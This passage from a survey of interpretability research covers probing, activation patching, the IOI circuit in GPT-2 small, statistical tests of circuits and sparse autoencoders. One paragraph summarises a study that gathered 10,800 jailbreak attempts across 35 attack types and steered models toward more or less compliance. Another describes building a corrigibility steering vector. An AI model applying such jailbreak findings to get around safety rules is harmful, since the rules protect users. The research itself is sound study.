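where *η* sets the size of the step. Take *h* = (0.2, 0.9) and *η* = 0.5. The score is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so *p* is 0.38 and the probe wrongly predicts "singular". The step adds 0.5 · 0.62 · (2, −1), which gives *h*′ = (0.82, 0.59). The score rises to 1.05 and *p* to 0.74.

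The probe is bound to improve because the step is designed to improve it, so the important result is whether the language model also improves. In the example with *h*₁ and *h*₂, moving *h*₂ would fix all of the probe's mistakes but would not correct any of the language model's verbs. Alishahi and colleagues report that the change did improve the language model's own results, which is evidence that the model used the information the probes had found.

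The researchers had to know the correct number in advance, so the experiment demonstrates a cause but doesn't offer a practical way to repair a model. A step in the probe's direction can also change other information correlated with number, which might explain part of the improvement. Activation patching doesn't require computing a direction, because it copies activations from another run of the same network.

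The table lists *Under the Hood* as a probing paper because most of its findings came from the probes. If it were labeled as an intervention paper, 2018 would have one of those rather than none.

### When interventions, circuits and sparse features arrived

Activation patching reached BlackboxNLP in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit two papers from that year with first applying it to neural networks. One was Geiger, Richardson and Potts's BlackboxNLP paper on how networks handle negation and entailment between words.

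In *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) combined probes with interventions to follow grammatical gender through a French-to-English translation system. They detected gender with the probes in the vectors of every token in both languages, and concluded that the system transfers it by several routes. At the 2022 workshop, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues presented a method for learning small interventions in language models.

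By 2025 interventions were the main method of six full papers, which studied quite different behaviour. In *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, Arnold and Gröbner (2025) studied "with" phrases, which can describe an action ("ate the soup with a spoon") or a thing ("ate the soup with noodles"). Google's Gemma-2 was more likely to continue with an instrument, such as the spoon. Rescaling the output of a single attention head reduced instruments to 33% of the continuations and raised descriptions of the thing to 36%.

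Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can choose the wrong answer in advance. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, trained a linear classifier to recognise the numerical patterns that single units respond to, and used it to rank the units by importance. They could then change the 50 highest-ranked units to make a model produce a chosen digit in the ones place of a sum more than 80% of the time, and in the tens place nearly 70% of the time. This is better evidence than damaging the model's arithmetic, which almost any large disturbance would do.

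Some earlier work had suggested that certain units control which language a model writes in. Xie, Kim and colleagues tested this on models that had been told which language to use (*Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, 2025). Changing the units reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average, and the effect varied between models and tasks. The changes also altered the content of the text.

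*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the same design as *Under the Hood*. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 attempts to get models to break their rules, using 35 kinds of attack. They trained probes to predict from the hidden states which attempts would succeed, then used the probes to make the models more or less compliant. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they had been trained on but generalised poorly to others. Nonlinear probes produced larger and more reliable changes in behaviour than linear ones, so the usual linear probe may miss part of what makes an attack succeed.

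Sparse representations appeared at the workshop before sparse autoencoders did. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues presented sparse sentence vectors in 2018, reasoning that a vector with few active entries is easier to interpret. Templeton's *Word Equations* (2021) rewrote each word's vector as a combination of a few other words' vectors, so that every entry was labelled with a word or a grammatical concept. A sparse autoencoder also uses a few entries from a large dictionary, but it learns the dictionary from a network's activations, and people then have to work out what the entries mean. Templeton later worked on sparse autoencoders at Anthropic.

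None of the 42 papers from 2021 uses a sparse autoencoder or searches for a circuit. In 2025, sparse autoencoders were the main method of two full papers, and one of the six intervention papers presented circuit-tracer, a library for finding circuits. Its first author, Michael Hanna, had used a different method at the 2021 workshop. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) tested BERT by having it complete sentences about what kind of thing a word refers to. The 2025 shared task also covered circuits, along with the related problem of finding where a model represents a particular variable.

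### Who used these methods first

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in research on images, and it first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. Olah later said the term was meant to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. Some of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. By then, other researchers had been studying the insides of language networks for about five years.

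Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' aims and methods were new for image networks but continued existing work on language. The dates they collect support them on several methods:

| Method | Earlier work on language | Later work by the mechanistic community |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | From 2016 | Linear probes, 2023–2024 |
| Study of single units | From 2017, often checked by interventions | Units with several meanings, from 2020 |
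| Activation patching | Two papers in 2020 | A 2022 guide that credits a paper of that year |
| Sparse representations | From 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 |

Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the mechanistic community, wrote the guide in the table. In it, he credited activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, yet he classed patching as mechanistic and ROME as not. Saphra and Wiegreffe give this as an example of how hard the boundary had become to draw.

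Mechanistic researchers and language researchers read different work. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only meetings, and some members opposed publishing at all for fear that it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know the community existed. When its papers began to appear at conferences, several language researchers publicly complained about missing citations. Belinkov wrote that one paper left out about five years of work on the same topics, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing.

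The mechanistic community says its main contribution is a more ambitious goal. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A probe shows that a layer contains some information, whereas reverse engineering the model would show each step that uses it. Their best-known early result was about induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, these heads attend to what followed the first "A" and predict "B". Language researchers had already described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the new work explained how pairs of heads act together. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond earlier studies.

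In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. This distinction is difficult to check, and it fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's view that the label often describes who wrote a paper more than what the paper does.

Their account comes from one side of the dispute, as Saphra presented work at the first BlackboxNLP. The paper also sorts researchers into the two communities by their background and networks, which leaves room for judgement. But the authors thank Olah and Nanda for discussion and feedback, and credit the newer community with much of the field's growth and popularity.

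Language researchers had a convincing intervention in 2018 and activation patching in 2020, yet no paper in the BlackboxNLP counts for 2018 or 2021 has an intervention as its main method. Even the 2020 patching paper, which appeared at BlackboxNLP, doesn't seem to have led many others there to take up the method. Interventions became common at the workshop only after the mechanistic community had taken up language models. The timing is consistent with influence from that community but doesn't prove it, because generative models spread through the workshop in the same years.

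The organisers have tried to bring the groups together. In 2023 the workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Nanda conceded that the community's new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to venues that specialise in language. *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability first among its topics and probing fourth, but only three of that year's 28 full-paper abstracts contain the word "mechanistic".

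## Activation patching and circuits at the ICML 2024 workshop

In July 2024, mechanistic interpretability had its first workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with 93 accepted papers. By then activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, was one of the field's standard experiments. Researchers combine many such experiments to find circuits. Two of the workshop's five prize papers were about how far to trust the results.

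### What the organisers asked for and which papers can be traced

The call for papers on ICML's workshop site had six headings: techniques, exploratory analysis, superposition, applications, scaling and automation, and basic science. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The call doesn't mention rules, trees or tables, the main subjects of the first WHI. The organisers acknowledged the criticism that the field studies cherry-picked toy tasks, and they asked for cases where its methods beat simpler ones, such as linear probes, in a fair comparison.

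Some of the people involved in the dispute over who first used these methods took part in the workshop. Atticus Geiger, whose 2020 BlackboxNLP paper was among the first to use activation patching, organised it with Neel Nanda and five others. Naomi Saphra was on the panel.

First prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) took second prize for *InversionView*, a way to read what activations contain, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) took third for *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Honourable mentions went to Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), a critique of experiments like patching, and to a paper on sparse autoencoders in models that play board games.

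Each of the five papers has a different main method. The first-prize paper counts as concept-based, judging by its title. *InversionView* counts as probing because it trains a network to read activations, though that network is not a classifier. The third-prize paper falls under interventions, Mueller's essay under "other", and the board-game paper under sparse autoencoders.

Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Interpretability-in-Large-Language-Models*, a copy of a public reading list, dates at least 17 papers to 15 July. Four of them won prizes at the workshop, so the other 13 were probably there too. Context Awesome's *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models*, a sample from the same list, marks four more as workshop papers, three on vision networks and one on how language models represent mental states. This brings the total to 22 of the 93 papers, but percentages would mean little because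 a reading list about language models is a biased source. Only one of the 22 titles mentions activation patching, but both Huang and Shi relied on it in their experiments.

### Copying one activation between two sentences

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called completing such sentences indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task.

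Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The logit difference for this sentence is

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John", because exp(3.5) is about 33. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which scored higher than the other name 99.3% of the time.

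To find out which parts of the model are responsible, a researcher needs a second sentence that differs only in the relevant respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer became "John". The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Clean run: run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
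2. Corrupted run: run the model on the changed sentence and record the two logits.
3. Patched run: run the changed sentence again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there.
4. Calculate how much of the original logit difference came back:

recovery = (LD of patched run − LD of corrupted run) / (LD of clean run − LD of corrupted run).

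A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Here are invented numbers for three heads.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | LD | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 15.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Head A patched | 13.1 | 14.5 | −1.4 | 0.3 |
| Head B patched | 12.0 | 15.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
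| Head C patched | 11.8 | 16.0 | −4.2 | −0.1 |

For head A, the recovery is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3, so its output carries some of the information that separates the two sentences. Head B's output makes no difference, and head C's output makes the right answer less likely.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer partly because of heads like C. If the model could choose only between the two names, "Mary" would have a probability of 2.9% in the corrupted run and 1.5% with head C patched. A researcher looking at probabilities could easily miss such a small change.

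A single patch on one pair of sentences is weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to make these methods usable by non-experts, notes that researchers normally repeat the patch across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

The method of corrupting the sentence also affects the results. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of swapping the words. When Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. A researcher using noise might therefore conclude that the model looks up facts in those layers, even though swapping words gives much weaker evidence for it.

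On the IOI task, adding noise to the words made one head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found it helpful. This head normally detects that a name has occurred before, but with noise it largely stopped attending to the earlier name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's usual mechanisms because it produces inputs unlike those in the training data. ROAR's inventors had the same worry about images with deleted pixels. Swapping words avoids the problem because both sentences are ordinary English.

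### From single patches to a circuit

Patching every head once shows which heads matter, but not how they work together. A head can affect the answer directly or pass information to a later head that does. Wang and colleagues distinguished these cases with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network.

They worked in the opposite direction from the procedure above. They started with an intact sentence, inserted activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for a drop in the logit difference. They traced the circuit backwards:

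1. They patched the direct path from each head to the output at the last word. Three heads turned out to support the right name strongly, and two opposed it.
2. They examined what the three supporting heads do. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. They also copied: when the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them name mover heads.
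3. They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. This revealed four more heads.
4. They repeated the search for the heads on which those four depend.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. The four heads from step 3, the S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the last position and reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

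The procedure doesn't require all seven groups. The two opposing heads make the model less likely to output the name they attend to, perhaps to prevent overconfidence. Backup name movers normally do little, but they take over when researchers disable the regular ones.

Zhang and Nanda later tried to rediscover the circuit by patching whole heads and measuring the logit difference. Every head they detected was in the circuit, but they found only one of the three name movers. Simple patching therefore seems to miss a lot that path patching and manual inspection can find.

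The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward parts of the layers, so its 26 heads explain only the attention part of the computation. Disabling any one feed-forward part after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Researchers test a circuit by running it alone. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the activations of every head outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The averages preserve what these sentences share, such as their grammar, but remove information about which name is repeated. Setting the activations to zero is simpler, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and later parts of the network may rely on the activations' usual average.

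They proposed three criteria:

- A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model.
- It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

A circuit should be complete and minimal as well as faithful. Suppose two heads can each supply the right name, and a researcher finds only one of them. The circuit with that head gives the right answer, so it looks faithful. The researcher can reveal the missing head by disabling the known one in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails, while the model still gives the right name using the other head. Minimality is needed because the whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit but explains nothing.

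Wang and colleagues' circuit did clearly better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

### Reading what a head passes on

Patching can show that a head matters without showing what information it carries. Wang and colleagues identified that information with experiments designed for each group of heads. Using a probe would have required them to guess the information in advance. Huang and colleagues wanted to read it more directly. They reasoned that an activation contains whatever is common to all the inputs that produce it. For example, if "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give nearly the same activation, but sentences about other people don't, then the activation represents the subject "John".

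For an activation *z*, InversionView looks for the set of inputs

{*x* : *D*(*f*(*x*), *z*) ≤ *ε*},

where *f*(*x*) is the activation that input *x* produces at the same place, *D* measures distance and *ε* is a threshold. There are far too many possible sentences to try them all. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate likely inputs from an activation, ran those inputs through the original model and kept the ones whose activations were close enough. This final check removes wrong guesses. It can't reveal kinds of input that the second network never generates, and missing inputs would make the activation look more specific than it is. In one of their studies they checked for this by listing the inputs exhaustively.

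Their simplest example is a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It was right 99.53% of the time. For an input where "g" occurs three times, the activation after the first attention layer was close to those of inputs with three or four g's. After the feed-forward part of that layer, only inputs with three g's remained close, so this part had made the count more precise. In the next layer, the activation at the colon matched inputs with three of any letter. The model had kept the number and mostly dropped the letter, which it no longer needed. Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to confirm that the count follows this path through the model.

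Huang and colleagues also tested InversionView on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. For one name mover head, every input in the set had the same indirect object as the original sentence, "Justin", which fits the idea that the head copies this name. Their interpretations differed from Wang and colleagues' for only three of the 26 heads, and the earlier methods had also had difficulty with those three. This agreement is good evidence for both interpretations because the two teams used quite different methods. But Huang and colleagues chose the threshold so that the sets would show coherent concepts, which gives a researcher some room to find what they expect.

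The most useful result came from a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers with 98.01% accuracy. To predict the first digit of the answer, the model combines the two hundreds digits with a carry from the tens, but it doesn't reliably use a carry that starts in the ones place. In 347 + 255, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from 7 + 5 makes this 10, so the correct answer begins with 6 instead of 5. Huang and colleagues found that this weakness accounts for all of the model's mistakes, which makes their explanation more convincing than one that only described its successes.

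The method still requires a person to inspect the generated inputs place by place. The largest model in the paper, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues studied only a few of its important heads without attempting a full explanation.

### Statistical tests of six published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned criteria much like Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests. They treat a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Everything outside the circuit gets activations from a corrupted input. Three of their tests are strict:

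- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the examples. With the tolerance the researchers chose, the circuit's true share of wins must lie between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** After the circuit has been removed, the score of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should change the result more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random. The cut-off is 90% of the random connections.

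The tests covered six circuits. Two came from models that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained transformers. Among these, the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation.

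| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the only model here trained on ordinary text at scale, failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or about 50% in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model's behavior.

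These failures don't mean that the circuits are wrong. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail. Passing the equivalence and independence tests can also mislead. A circuit passes when the data show no significant difference or dependence, so almost any circuit would pass with too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit.

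They also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits imitated the model better than random circuits about 90% of the model's size. This is strong evidence that the researchers who found the circuits weren't just lucky, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. If each connection had an independent 90% chance of being in a random circuit, the circuit would include all of 50 important connections only 0.5% of the time.

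A common way to test a circuit is to remove it and measure how much the model's performance drops. When researchers replaced activations with those from corrupted sentences, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. The performance drop alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit.

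### How patching can miss a cause

Mueller objects to an assumption behind all of these experiments, that a part of the network caused an output only if changing that part changes the output. Philosophers have known counterexamples for decades. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment and it breaks, neither rock counts as a cause by this test, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway.

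The same can happen with two units in a network. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on a clean sentence and 0 on a corrupted one, and only two units carry the relevant information. The middle column describes a network in which either unit alone is enough, and the last column describes one that needs both.

| Units with clean activations | LD if either is enough | LD if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
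| Both | 4 | 4 |
| First only | 4 | 0 |
| Second only | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting one unit at a time in the clean run has no effect in the middle column, so it misses both causes. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as Zhang and Nanda did, would find them, since either unit restores the full difference. But copying clean activations one unit at a time misses both units in the last column, where corrupting either one in the clean run would have revealed it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching in both directions, and Mueller agrees.

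Backup heads are harder to find in this way because they become important only after something else has failed. Mueller suggests disabling the heads already found and searching again. Testing combinations of components would be a more general solution, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller therefore recommends searches that build up a set one component at a time. Mueller also recommends using varied data, since two components that act alike on one narrow task may differ on another.

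A separate problem is that the cause of a cause may not affect the final outcome. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker. Likewise, one component of a network can strongly affect a second, which can affect the output, even though changing the first makes no difference to the output. If researchers keep only components that affect the output, they lose the earlier steps that explain how later ones arise.

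Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers in citations, which may have more to do with the example texts than with counting. Including the causes of every feature in this way would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

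It is less clear how often patching misses causes in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown two simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. The effects of causes usually add up, so removing one still has some effect. But backup heads exist, and compressed networks often work nearly as well as the originals, which suggests a lot of redundancy. Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Patching would then repeatedly miss the same kinds of features rather than random ones, which makes it harder to accept a few omissions in exchange for a manageable search.

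### Circuit discovery in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ICML 2025) is a shared benchmark for these methods, with four tasks and five models. In its comparison of methods for finding circuits, the best were attribution patching and its relatives, along with methods that learn by optimisation which parts of the network to keep.

Attribution patching estimates the result of a patch from gradients instead of carrying it out. For a component with activation *a*, the estimate is

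change in LD ≈ (*a* in clean run − *a* in corrupted run) · (gradient of LD with respect to *a*).

Patching each of GPT-2 small's heads separately takes 144 patched runs for each pair of sentences. The estimate needs only the clean run, the corrupted run and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Like any linear approximation, it can be wrong when the network's response is strongly nonlinear, as in the example where either unit is enough, because the gradient at the clean run would be zero for both units.

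The other part of *MIB* tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. Distributed alignment search did best. It learns from examples which directions in activation space match a variable the researcher has specified. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. Mueller and colleagues take the benchmark as evidence of real progress, and it gives researchers a common way to compare methods. But a method can score higher than the others and still find incomplete circuits, so the ranking doesn't resolve the objections from 2024.

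The IOI task was still in use in 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used it to study sentences on which GPT-2 small fails. The paper reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the earlier 99.3%, probably because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct whenever the model ranked the right name above the other name in the sentence.

The fame of the IOI circuit has created a new problem for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. One obvious test is whether an agent can rediscover a published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, with its name movers and S-inhibition heads, and cites the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic. The model had apparently memorised the answer, so an agent that reproduces this circuit may have recalled it from training data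 instead of finding it by experiment.

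## Sparse autoencoders in workshop papers, 2024–2025

A circuit explains little unless researchers can say what its parts represent, and single units are often hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to rewrite activations in terms of a learned dictionary of features, hoping that each feature will have one meaning. They began applying the method to language models in 2023. By the end of 2025, they had tried it on board games, artificial languages and leaked email addresses, and two large comparisons had found that simpler methods generally did as well or better.

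### More features than dimensions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) attribute these mixed units to superposition. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each feature can have its own direction in activation space but not its own unit.

Suppose a layer has only two units but stores three topics.

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
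| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cooking | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Unit 1 has the same value for law and cooking, so it can't distinguish a contract from a recipe on its own, but the two units together can. A text about law with strength 2 produces the activations (−1.2, 1.6). The dot products with the three directions are −1.2 for sport, 2 for law and −0.56 for cooking. If negative values count as "absent", this correctly gives law as the only topic present.

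The scheme works less well when several topics occur together. Sport and law, each with strength 1, add up to (0.4, 0.8), so the dot product for each topic is 0.4 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are active at once. It was still a hypothesis in 2024, when the ICML workshop's call for papers listed "how and whether" networks use it among the field's open questions.

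### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of activations, without labels. The standard version, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used as their baseline, has an encoder and a decoder:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

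*x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

Here *x* holds the network's activations, *f* holds the strengths of the features and *x̂* is the reconstruction. *W* and *D* are weights, and *b* and *c* are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and has length 1. There are usually many more features than units. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. This sum is called an L1 penalty, and *λ* sets its weight.

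Take the three topics as the dictionary, use their directions as the encoder's weights, and set *b* and *c* to zero. For the activations (−1, 2), the encoder computes:

| Feature | Dot product | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | −1 | 0 |
| Law | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Cooking | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.2 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.32, 1.76). This misses the original by (0.32, 0.24), a distance of 0.4. If *λ* is 0.6, the loss is 0.4 + 0.6 · 2.2 = 1.72.

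During training, the penalty also makes features weaker than the best reconstruction requires, a problem called shrinkage. If the encoder gave "law" a strength of 1.9 instead, the error would grow to 0.5, but the penalty would fall from 1.32 to 1.14, lowering the total loss to 1.64.

Instead of using the penalty, the top-k variant keeps the *k* largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. It trains on the reconstruction error. For the activations (−1.5, 0.5), the encoder above gives 0, 1.3 and 0.5, and with *k* = 1 only the 1.3 for "law" remains. Some features may never be among the *k* largest, so they get no training. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, used a common remedy, an extra loss term that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

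Other variants keep a penalty but change how features are activated or what the penalty measures. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero. Karvonen and colleagues proposed *p*-annealing, which replaces the sum in the penalty with Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*ᵖ* and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At *p* = 1, four features of strength 1 add as much to the penalty as one feature of strength 4. At *p* = 0.5, the four features add 4 and the single feature adds 2, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features.

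### Board games, where the right features are known

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model should contain, so it is hard to say whether an autoencoder has found them. Karvonen and colleagues, whose paper won an honourable mention at the ICML 2024 workshop, avoided this problem by using models of chess and Othello. Each model was an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move from written records of games, 16 million for chess and 20 million for Othello. The records list only moves, but earlier researchers had shown that both models represent the state of the board internally. The natural features to look for are therefore facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares.

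The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth layer, and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes each fact about the board, finds the single feature that detects it best and averages the results. The measure of detection is the F1 score, which is high only if the feature is usually right when active and also rarely misses the fact.
- **Reconstruction** first finds the features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a given fact. It then uses all of them together to rebuild the board in 1,000 new games.

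| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the autoencoders found something the models had learned, not just patterns in the moves. Many saliency maps had failed this check. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that few features represent a single piece on a single square. When a feature for a common arrangement that includes a knight on f3 is active, there is almost always a knight on that square, but the feature is inactive on most other boards with a knight there. Many such features together can still describe the board.

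Linear probes did better on every measure, so the autoencoders lost information that was present in the activations. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled boards, while the autoencoders were trained without labels. The autoencoders also found features that nobody had specified in advance, including one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

Standard autoencoders with *p*-annealing did about as well as gated ones, which need 50% more computation each time they run. The new scores also separated autoencoders that older measures had rated equal. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096, as one would expect. But an autoencoder gets a higher score for finding features that the researchers thought of, and the scores don't test whether the features are useful for anything.

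### Steering vectors and artificial languages

Three of the 33 posters at MINT, the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on controlling models through their internals, have sparse autoencoders in the title. Two of these papers are mainly about where the method fails.

Researchers could use an autoencoder to explain a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), Mayne, Yang and Mahdi made a steering vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. They ran Google's Gemma 2 2B on 340 questions about corrigibility, each with a corrigible answer and with an alternative, and averaged the differences between the activations. They then put this vector through an autoencoder that Google had trained for the same model.

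The sparse autoencoder returned almost the same features for a steering vector as for a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had a strength of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and the next had 36.34 and 35.94. Most of the output came from the encoder's bias, *b*, because steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't help. Ordinary activations contain a component that is present whatever the text, and the bias is there to cancel it. Steering vectors are made by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removes that component and leaves the bias with nothing to cancel.

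A steering vector can also contain negative amounts of a feature, but the ReLU stops the encoder from outputting them. In the example with three topics, the vector (0.6, −0.8) means "less law", but the encoder gives 0.6 for sport, 0 for law and 0.28 for cooking, so a reader would conclude that the vector adds sport and cooking. In a real steering vector, Mayne and colleagues found a feature that was rarely active on either set of answers but appeared in the encoder's output because it pointed nearly opposite to a feature that the vector suppressed. Negative amounts are common, since 51.2% of the features active on either set were stronger on the alternative answers.

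Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the activations for both answers and then subtracting, though each decomposition adds error. Their results give reason for caution about using autoencoders on vectors unlike their training data, but don't settle whether the features are sound on ordinary activations.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on ordinary activations in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and very simple English sentences. Each model produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. The researchers then replaced the activations after the first layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how often the output was still valid.

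| Language | L1 penalty | Top-k | Top-k, with inputs and reconstructions normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.01% | 49.27% | 0.06% |
| Arithmetic | 33.31% | 99.88% | 0.00% |
| English | 0.29% | 92.46% | 0.37% |

These are averages over several sizes and levels of sparsity. Normalising, which means rescaling the vectors to a standard size, could ruin an otherwise good autoencoder. Top-k usually did better than the L1 penalty, although no setting was best throughout.

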